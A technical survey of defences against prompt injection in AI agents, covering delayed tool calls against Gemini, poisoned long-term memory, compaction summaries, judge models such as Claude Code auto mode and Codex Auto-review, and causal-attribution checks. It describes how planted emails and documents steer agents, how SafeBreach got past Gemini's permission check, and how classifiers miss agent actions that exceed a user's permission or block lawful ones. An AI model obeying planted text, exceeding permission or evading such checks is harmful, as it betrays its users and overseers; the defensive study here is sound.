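Google's assistant Gemini has been the main test of defences against delayed calls, because researchers kept returning to it as Google tightened its checks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger started in 2023, when the product was still called Bard. He found that Google already prevented planted text from making the assistant call the Workspace functions that read the user's email and documents, though it could still trigger the flight and hotel functions. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog, shows that this restriction lasted only until the end of the turn. After Gemini had retrieved a planted email, the user's next question made it search the user's documents and copy one into the chat. Google had already closed a route for sending such data out, which limited the harm.

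Gemini later gained a long-term memory for facts about its user, and the restriction appeared to cover the memory function too. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack that begins when a user asks for a summary of an uploaded document. Gemini includes the planted instruction in its summary, so the instruction reaches the next turn inside the assistant's own message. When the user continues the conversation, Gemini saves false facts about them.

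Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, reported 14 scenarios against Gemini's web, mobile and voice assistants, using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents on their own accounts. They grouped the scenarios into five classes:

- misleading the user within one conversation
- planting false memories (for which they relied on Rehberger's demonstration)
- misusing the functions of the agent that read the planted text
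- starting a different agent, for example to open a window through a smart-home system
- launching other apps on the phone, for example to stream video of the user

Gemini already had a defence against the fourth class. A central model plans the work and hands it to specialised agents. Only the central model can start an agent, and each agent keeps its context private. But an agent must return its output to the central model, and that output contained the planted text, so the central model could then start a different agent on a later turn.

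Google responded with several layers of defence, including classifiers that filter out malicious instructions and a system that prompts the user to confirm risky operations (Google, 2025). It also blocked delayed calls. When Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach tried the old technique again, Gemini rejected it every time.

Yair then varied the conversation to find out what the new check tested. Gemini still made a sensitive call if the user asked for it directly, or if Gemini proposed it and the user agreed. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) infers from this behaviour that the check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output, to see whether the reply made sense as permission. Google did not describe the check to the researchers in those terms. SafeBreach got past the check because the text the check read differed from what the user understood. The calls also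 reached long-term memory and recurring tasks, which Yair's earlier attacks had failed to change.

| Work | Reported to Google | Published | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, on Workspace | November 2023 | 2024 | Confirmed that it was tracking the issue |
| Embrace The Red, on memory | December 2024 | February 2025 | Rated the likelihood and impact as low |
| Nassi and colleagues | 22 February 2025 | August 2025 | More confirmations, stricter handling of links, better classifiers |
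| SafeBreach | 17 August 2025 | June 2026 | Confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped the attacks |

The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used SafeBreach's technique in the wild.

If SafeBreach is right about the check, it was an improvement on testing the user's message alone. In the invented conversation, Dana accepted an offer to archive an email, so a check that included the offer would detect that she had not agreed to send her correspondence to anyone. But the model wrote the offer after reading the attacker's text, so the attacker may have influenced it. The fix that Google confirmed was in the classifier, which has to recognise hostile text and is therefore as vulnerable to rewording as other filters.

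### Looking further back

A developer can extend the triggering-message check to cover more of the conversation. A window of ten user messages would catch the call after "Yes, thanks", but miss a call that came after ten more messages.

Waiting is also a risk for the attacker, because the conversation may end first. Suppose each message has a 90% chance of being followed by another. About 35% of conversations would then continue long enough for the summary request to leave a ten-message window, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Doubling the window would cut this to 12%, but it would also cause more false blocks, since the share of windows with at least one keyword would rise from 65% in the earlier example to 88%. These numbers are invented, but a longer window always means fewer missed attacks and more false blocks.

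Checking the window also relies on the user messages in it still being the user's. That may stop being true after compaction, in which a host program has a model summarise a long conversation and then continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that the vast majority of popular agents use compaction.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the host program stored the summary as a user message, so line 6 of the pseudocode would select the summary until the user wrote again. Summaries of long sessions are likely to contain "read" or "review", so the keyword check would probably block every guarded call until then.

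The error is more dangerous for a check that looks for permission in the message. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, which has a model turn the user's request into a list of permitted functions and arguments before the agent acts. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent. When Progent read the summary, its list allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. With a newer model writing the list, the share was still 59%. When Progent read only the user's own words, it never allowed the payment.

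Fei and colleagues added harmless function calls before and after the planted data. Under Claude Code's default summary instructions, summaries still kept the attacker's account number about as often as they did without the added calls, or more often.

Newer models did label injected instructions as suspicious, in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely labelled planted data. Fei and colleagues prove that this has a limit which no better summary can remove. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of everything the check reads when a legitimate source wrote a record, and $P_A$ the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the probabilities that the check allows a call using the record's account number in each case. Then

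$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A),$$

where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The reason is simple: a check that reads only text has to give the same text the same verdict, or the same chance of each verdict. If the attacker's notice matches a real one in format and content, the distance is 0, and the check allows the false account exactly as often as a true one. Planted instructions are easier to catch because ordinary notices seldom contain commands to an AI.

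Summaries can also introduce false permissions without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models office and coding tasks with a separate record of what they were allowed to do. On new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's presented an action as approved, contradicting the record. Some repeated an approval that had since been withdrawn. Replacing the false sentences with neutral text reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. Chu chose the pooled analysis after seeing the data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

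One way around summaries is to fix the agent's permissions at the user's first request, but users ask for other things later. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents with a fixed permission list completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent made a new list for each request.

Fei and colleagues instead let the agent read the summary but base the check only on the user's own messages, which the host program authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker action succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. When the summary arrived as a function result, the agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks, compared with 18 when the summary was in the same position without this protection. Some lists still allowed the attacker's call because the user's request had not specified the recipient. In October 2026, OpenAI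 made a simpler change to Codex, so the component that reviews its actions now attributes summaries to the assistant.

The equivalent for the triggering-message check is to keep Dana's own messages beside the summary, but the latest one may still be an innocent reply unrelated to the call.

### Keeping the whole conversation tainted

A developer can avoid choosing a window length by keeping one record for the whole session, as the defence in LivePI does. After the memory case, Rehberger similarly recommended that the user confirm every sensitive call once untrusted text has entered the conversation. This rule catches a delayed call no matter how long the attacker waits.

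How disruptive the rule is depends on how often the agent reads text from strangers. Dana's assistant mainly reads mail, so her conversations would be tainted within a minute or two and nearly every reply would need approval. The rule would rarely affect an agent that mostly works on her own stock records.

Nassi and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which Gemini could not launch other agents or update its memory after using a function that brings in outside data. They estimate that this rule and several other measures would together lower the likelihood of their attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely" on a scoring scheme adapted from car security, but they did not test the combination. The rule would still let an agent misuse its own functions, which is how one of their scenarios deleted calendar entries.

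Starting a new conversation would remove the email from the model's input, so the host program could reasonably let Dana clear the taint this way, unless the assistant has long-term memory.

### Memory between sessions

Instructions planted in an agent's memory can take effect in a later conversation. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed this with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service inserts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days. The victim asked the assistant to read a web page containing instructions that ended up in the summary. Days later, when the victim asked it to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker.

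Checking the user's messages, however many, would not have helped here, because the later session contained only a normal booking request. The text that caused the call was in the system instructions, the highest-ranking part of the model's input. Unit 42 ran the demonstration without Amazon's optional guardrails, and Amazon replied that the guardrails provide effective protection against such attacks.

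*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how long planted memories last. An email assistant read one malicious email, went through up to 100 harmless sessions, and then received a message in which the user discussed something private, such as their health or finances. The attack succeeded if the assistant emailed that information to the attacker. After 100 sessions with no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5 mini, depending on the type of memory. The success rate didn't fall steadily as the number of sessions grew, though it varied a lot with the order of the harmless conversations.

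The table shows the results of four defences for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that searches past conversations. Task success is the average over seven kinds of harmless task.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier answers |
| Store nothing after the session has read mail | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything learned from mail |
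| Store text in pieces of at most 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Small losses across several tasks |
| Label memories and block sending in tainted sessions | 0% | 71% | Reading mail and then sending |

With four test cases for each of five topics, a rate of 5% means one success. The short-piece defence is the weakest because an attacker can write a shorter text. The last defence extends the tainted conversation across sessions. The host program labels each memory that it saves after the assistant has read mail, and any session that retrieves a labelled memory becomes tainted. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for both models and every type of memory, and Piet and colleagues prove that the defence must have this effect. It also prevented the assistant from reading an email and replying to it in the same session.

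Some types of memory would make this problem much worse. Piet and colleagues tested one such type, a plain list of facts that the host program inserts in full into every session. A single fact saved from an email would then taint every later session, and the assistant could not send mail until someone deleted that fact. Memory that retrieves only relevant entries would taint fewer sessions.

Storing only Dana's own messages seems the best compromise in these results, though it would still store a customer's message that she pasted into her request.

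### Asking for confirmation

Asking the user to confirm a call just before it runs catches a delayed call however long the delay. It also lets the assistant keep reading and answering mail, but each call that would have been blocked in a tainted conversation becomes a question. Dana would probably accept one question before a payment, but if she had to answer twenty before the day's replies went out, she would learn to approve them without reading.

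The SafeBreach result is another reason for the host program to handle approval itself instead of accepting a reply in the conversation, where the assistant writes the question. Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before a sensitive operation. They left it out of their risk estimates because it relies on the user to notice the attack, and they advise it only as a last resort.

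An assistant should separately ask the user to confirm each write to memory, as Rehberger also recommends. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts, but only once it had saved the false entry. Asking first would let the user reject an invented age or nickname, but it would help less against a plausible entry. If a stranger's email led the assistant to propose saving new bank details for Dana's supplier, she could check them only by calling the supplier.

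Automatic summaries are harder to confirm because Bedrock writes them when a session ends, possibly by timing out, and the user may have left by then. A developer could hold the summary until the next session and show it to the user first, but few people would read a page of notes about last week's conversation before booking a train.

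## Asking a language model to judge the origin

A developer can replace a keyword check's word list with a second language model, the judge, which can interpret requests the list would block, such as "Read this invoice and pay it". The judge reads some of the message history and the proposed call, then decides whether the call serves the user's goal. It doesn't have to identify the message that triggered the call, so an attacker gains less by waiting for an innocent reply. But it has to infer the user's goal, sometimes from a history that includes a stranger's text.

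### OpenAI's check on function calls

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* is a judge of this kind. Before a function executes, it receives the recent conversation, the user's goal and the proposed calls with their arguments. After the function returns, it checks whether the result fits the request. In one example, it flags the result of a weather lookup that also returns the user's bank balance.

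The judge returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action is misaligned. The developer sets the confidence needed to flag a call, which is 0.7 in the documentation's example. The check is not meant to flag actions that clumsily help with the user's goal. By default, OpenAI's toolkit rejects a flagged call but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user.

This judge should handle two of Dana's earlier conversations better than the keyword check did. It should allow a payment after "Read this invoice and pay it", because she asked for one. After "Yes, thanks", the judge also reads the offer she accepted, so it has reason to block the email to the attacker. It would probably still allow the agent to send the price list to a second address, because that request is inside the message Dana pasted. It would also allow a payment to an account number that a criminal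 had changed on the invoice, because she asked the agent to pay the invoice.

OpenAI has published two sets of accuracy figures, which differ greatly. The table shows the share of attacks that the judge caught while flagging at most 1% of harmless samples.

| | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 500 synthetic | 949 from AgentDojo and 537 synthetic |
| Harmless samples | 500 synthetic | 97 from AgentDojo |
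| Attacks caught by GPT-4.1 mini (the default judge) | 98.6% | 0% |
| Attacks caught by GPT-5 | 99.8% | 58.5% |

The 0% looks worse than it is. One false alarm among 97 harmless samples is a rate of 1.03%, which exceeds the limit, so a single harmless sample with the same confidence score as the clearest attacks would be enough to produce this result. The default judge scored 0.9865 out of 1 on a measure that uses the whole range of thresholds. The later test has too few harmless samples to measure low false-alarm rates, which matter most when attacks are rare.

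Even with the rates from OpenAI's earlier test, a judge would block many legitimate calls. In the hypothetical month with 20 injected calls among 10,000, a judge that caught 98.6% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless calls would block nearly all 20 attacks, but also about 100 legitimate calls. One in six blocked calls would be an attack, compared with one in 29 for the hypothetical keyword check.

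The second checkpoint also doubles the delay, from about 12 to 24 seconds for a task with eight calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, the delay would be just over a minute.

### Judging a written permission

Language models can judge well when someone has written down who may do what. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 50 scenarios, each with four versions of one operation, such as a refund, that differ only in the evidence about who authorised it. The operation is allowed in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong.

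Two of the eight judges, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, were right on all 160 test cases. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 lawful ones. On a harder set of 1,215 requests taken from software access policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests. As a second reviewer after Qwen3.5-27B, gpt-oss-safeguard prevented one wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests.

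The smaller judge, Qwen3.5-9B, failed to give a usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases when it had to list its findings and evidence in a set format. Each failure blocked the operation, so a simple count of blocks would have credited the judge with preventing attacks it had never assessed. Software that forced the output into the right format fixed this. A developer should therefore log failed reviews separately from refusals.

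No attacker wrote any of the evidence in these cases, but a judge reading an agent's history also has to tell Dana's words apart from a stranger's.

### Whether models know who is speaking

Ye and colleagues measured this with role probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token, and predicts some property of the text. If Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on ordinary conversations, the probes could have learned that questions come from users and analysis from the model. They instead took passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different role tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were identical, a probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, they defined

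$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the probe assigns to the user role.

They then took 200 real conversations and measured the Userness of the users' text, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags. Inside tool tags, Userness stayed at 76–88% across four open-weight models, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Userness would have dropped to around zero if the tags determined how the models identified the speaker.

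Userness also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send out a private file, and used 212 templates to present the same instruction in different ways. In 1,000 attempts, attack success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the instruction to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The paper's own attack, which imitates a model's private reasoning, exploits the same confusion.

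A template could also affect success in ways unrelated to roles, but Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that a template claimed. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate roles better.

Leong's probes identified whether text was labelled as coming from the system, the user, a retrieved document or memory, apparently by detecting its formatting. Their accuracy on four open-weight models was 97.5–100%, where guessing would give 25%, but it fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. Accuracy was also near its maximum at layer 0, before the models had done much processing.

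Leong tested this further on two models, using 2,160 texts for each. The texts presented the same instructions as coming from either the user or a retrieved document, with role tokens, quotation marks and position held equal or balanced. The probes still told the two sources apart with 95–100% accuracy. However, they separated two ways of attributing text to the same source just as easily. Probes trained on first-person wording also did about as well as guessing, or worse, on third-person wording, and vice versa. Under rules Leong had fixed in advance, the high accuracy at layer 0 meant that the test could not show whether the models represent origin itself.

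The two sets of results are compatible because information can be present in a model without having much effect on what the model does. Leong's probes show that information about the tags is present in the activations, which is unsurprising since the tags are part of the input. Ye and colleagues tested what happens when the tags and the style disagree, and found that the style usually had the larger effect.

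Removing the tags destroyed Leong's signal but barely changed the result in a short conversation that Ye and colleagues examined, where the model's reasoning registered as 83% reasoning without its tags and 85% with them. The results probably differ because the conversation kept the style of each role, while Leong's texts may have had little to distinguish the sources once the formatting was gone.

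Neither study tested a judge. But a judge is also a language model, so if it reads the full history, it could mistake a stranger's sentence for part of Dana's request, as the agent does. An attacker can also revise a text until it gets past the judge, as Nasr and colleagues did with filter models.

### Hiding the untrusted text from the judge

The host program can identify which messages are function results and leave them out of the judge's input. The judge then compares the function call with the user's messages, without reading the function result, such as an email, that may have caused the call.

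Claude Code's auto mode works this way, with a classifier approving actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project pass without review, while actions such as shell commands and web requests go to the classifier. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same input and writes out its reasoning.

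The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes function results because they can contain hostile text. If a file contains an instruction to upload stored passwords, the classifier doesn't need to see it, because the user never asked for the upload. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, which might contain a persuasive but wrong argument that an action is safe.

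Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier missed more actions that went beyond the user's request when it also saw the agent's messages and the function results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The table gives the error rates of the chosen design.

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
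|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate is uncertain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding untrusted text doesn't prevent these errors, because the classifier misjudges the user's own words.

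An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much higher error rates on vague requests. It gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. Other judges did well on written permissions, which suggests that the main difficulty is working out what an imprecise request allows.

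People reviewing the same kinds of action may do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

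Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This gives little information about the classifier because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Johann Rehberger later demonstrated an attack that got through auto mode in three of five runs.

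### Other choices of what the judge reads

Codex's reviewer reads more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally runs.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a language model reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of injected actions in three categories, such as uploading secrets. With other categories included, such as destructive deletions, it denied 90.2% of injected actions, although many of the additional misses were cases that researchers also considered minor. The paper also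 describes cases in which attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

In the Trajectory Labs test, Auto-review reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Auto mode could not have achieved nearly as large a reduction, because attacks on the Claude models almost never succeeded even without it. The test therefore can't establish which judge is better. OpenAI has also released a new version of its reviewer since the test.

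Other designs give the judge less context. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" that receives only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Parker accepts that this limits the critic's context but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner sees only the user's instruction and lists the permitted actions. Fixed rules then block functions that are not on the list, and a further step checks whether the arguments match the user's intent. *AgentVisor* (2026) compromises by also giving the judge the earlier calls and a short summary or status for each result.

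| Judge | What it reads besides the proposed call | How a stranger's text can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* | Recent conversation, and each function result | Directly |
| Codex Auto-review | User's messages, agent's updates, relevant calls and results | Directly |
| *AgentVisor* | Trusted instructions, earlier calls, short summaries of results | Through the summaries and arguments |
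| Claude Code auto mode | User's messages and earlier calls | Through the arguments |

Even the last design doesn't keep all untrusted text out of the judge's input. If Dana's assistant quotes a supplier's email in a reply, the supplier's words are in the arguments of `send_email`, and the judge has to read them.

Labels can mislead this kind of judge when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as a user message, which makes any task look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while that agent's history still contains the real user's messages. The classifier runs again when the results come back, in case the second agent has read something hostile, but then it only adds a warning.

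### Details that came from content

A judge that cannot read function results cannot verify details taken from them. When Dana writes "Read this invoice and pay it", auto mode's classifier would receive her sentence and a call to `make_payment` with an amount and an account number that are not in her message. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent acts on a job whose identifier the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

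The classifier could block every such call, which would stop Dana's payment, or allow them all, which would also let through a payment to a criminal's account. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for summaries applies here too, because the classifier has no basis for different verdicts on two account numbers that look equally plausible. Anthropic leans towards blocking. When a user asked the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, the rules called for a block, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

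*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but in one, the program that the command ran also destroyed a protected file, while the other was safe. The table shows how one judge model did when given different information.

| What the judge read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
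|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the effects observed in a trial run | 1.0% | 0% |

With no judge, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Reading more of the dialogue made the judge stricter but no better at telling the safe and dangerous twins apart. Nearly all the false blocks disappeared when the judge could observe what the command did. It then did better without the dialogue, perhaps because destroying a protected file was never part of the user's request in these tasks. Claude Code's auto mode, tested on the same tasks, blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins but let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

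Wu and colleagues get the observed effects by running each command in a sandbox without network access and undoing it if the judge rejects it. This works for file changes, but a program can't undo a payment or an email. The host program can instead look up facts that the attacker doesn't control, such as whether Dana has paid this supplier at the same account before, and give them to the judge.

Anthropic has extended its classifier in a similar way. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, found attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Such facts help only where a record exists, and there would be none for the first payment to a new supplier.

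## Testing what caused the call

Some defences run an experiment instead of asking a model to judge a call. After the model proposes a call, the host program changes the untrusted text and tests whether the model would still make the call. These defences try to measure what caused the call, whereas the check on the triggering message assumes that the newest user message did.

Suppose Dana asks for a summary and the assistant proposes to email her correspondence to a stranger. If the host program deletes the supplier's email from the history and runs the model again, the model should no longer propose the call, because nothing else in the history suggests it. If Dana had instead asked the assistant to tell Tom that Thursday works, the model would still propose that message after the deletion.

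The simple experiment fails on "Read this invoice and pay it". Without the email, the model has no amount or account number, so it doesn't make Dana's payment either. Much of the difference between the defences below is in how they handle this case.

### Comparing support from the user and from the email

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how strongly each part of the history supports a proposed call. Their check runs only on privileged calls, such as those that write, send or execute something. For a call $Y$ and a part $X$ of the context $C$, the leave-one-out score is

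$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

Here $P(Y \mid C)$ is the probability that a model produces the call given the whole context, and $C \setminus X$ is the context with $X$ deleted. $X$ is either the user's request, $U$, or one piece of untrusted text, $S$, which in practice is one function result. Long calls produce larger differences, so the program divides each score by the number of tokens in the call, which gives $\bar\Delta$. It flags a function result when

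$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau.$$

The developer sets the threshold $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 0, the program flags any function result that supports the call more than the user's request does. Raising $\tau$ makes the program flag more results.

The table applies this to three of Dana's conversations, with invented log-probabilities and calls of 20 tokens each.

| Request and proposed call | Full history | Without Dana's request | Without the email | Support from Dana | Support from the email |
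|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the email; the model emails a stranger | −2 | −4 | −42 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Tell Tom that Thursday works; the model emails Tom | −2 | −42 | −3 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Read the invoice and pay it; the model pays | −2 | −22 | −38 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the first row, deleting the email lowers the log-probability by 40, or 2.0 per token, while deleting Dana's request lowers it by only 0.1 per token. With $\tau = 0$, the program flags the email in the first and third rows. The flag in the third row is a mistake, but it doesn't stop the payment, because CausalArmor cleans the text instead of blocking the call. A second model rewrites the flagged email to remove instructions and keep facts. The program also replaces the agent's reasoning after the email with a placeholder, since that reasoning may already follow the planted instruction. The agent then chooses its next action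 again, and the program executes it without testing it again.

Commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities that the formula needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them in the agent's place. The score therefore measures what would have caused the small model to make the call. In tests with different small models, those with more than 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks.

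On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.29% of cases on average across three agent models and three attack templates. Without the step that replaces the agent's reasoning, they succeeded in 1.75%. Harmless tasks took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as with no defence. On DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue in response, the defence reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

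Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that an agent makes a malicious call in $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}| \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

$|\mathcal{Y}_{\text{mal}}|$ is the number of malicious calls available, $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent prefers the right call when the untrusted text is absent, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right call over a malicious one. The proof assumes that the margins $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both positive, so it can't show that the cleaning works.

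### The same call with a value from another source

Ahad and colleagues tested whether this kind of score makes calls like Dana's payment look like attacks. They first examined 29 privileged calls from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request had the stronger support in 75.0% of cases when the user had supplied the value the call needed, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to look the value up.

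Those tasks differed in many other ways, so Ahad and colleagues built the 24 matched cases mentioned earlier, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. As in the example of Alice's account number, the two versions of each case differed only in whether the user or a legitimate function supplied the necessary value.

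The score was the user's support minus the support from untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. It fell in all 24 cases with both models used to calculate it, by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. The measure was working as designed, since the support had moved to the new source of the value. With $\tau = 0$, this harmless change turned an "allow" into a flag in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

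Ahad and colleagues also scored unauthorised calls that used the same function for a different purpose, such as sending the money to Mallory. These scored as more attack-like than the authorised calls, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The score therefore helps distinguish attacks, but moving a value to a harmless source changed it about twice as much as removing the user's permission did.

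No threshold separated the two kinds of call cleanly.

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorised calls flagged | Unauthorised calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | $\tau = 0$ | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama | Set to flag no authorised call | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma | $\tau = 0$ | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma | Set to flag no authorised call | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

A developer who blocked every flagged call would have to choose between stopping many ordinary payments and missing most of these unauthorised ones.

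CausalArmor itself loses less, because it responds to a flag by cleaning. The score triggered cleaning in 18 of 26 harmless privileged calls, and cleaning took about 2.4 seconds on average. That weakens the claim that CausalArmor rarely needs this step, but it doesn't show that users' tasks fail, as long as the cleaning model leaves the account number unchanged. Ahad and colleagues also had to reconstruct the method from its description, because they found no released code. Their version let through 3.4% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with at most 0.62% in any of Kim and colleagues' tests on that benchmark, so the two versions are not identical.

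### Giving a judge only the influential text

Influence can also be used to select evidence for a second model, which makes the decision. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of a later one. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the request, the function results and the proposed call. The program picks the three stretches of untrusted text with the highest attention weights for the call and extends each to 210 tokens. The second model receives these passages, the user's task, the call and written rules on what counts as an injection. One rule exempts instructions that the user's task requires.

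With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while completion of legitimate tasks fell from 73% to 71%. Task completion fell further on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose legitimate tasks often involve following instructions from third parties. AgentWatcher stopped every attack there, but the agent completed only 48.3% of legitimate tasks. Each check took about eight seconds, so the paper recommends running it only for risky calls.

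In Ahad and colleagues' matched cases, AgentWatcher could separate authorised from unauthorised calls when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 calls in each group. It is reasonable to flag a history that contains a hostile instruction, but the user's permission had not changed. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on cut attack success from 16% to 0% and task completion from 60% to 28%. An attacker might therefore be able to obstruct ordinary work by planting a contradiction, although Ahad and colleagues did not test that.

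Deleting one passage at a time also works poorly when two emails carry the same planted instruction. Deleting either one changes little because the other still supports the call, so both get low scores. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence too thinly for their check to detect, but they argue that this is hard in practice because some passage has to turn the rest into an immediate request.

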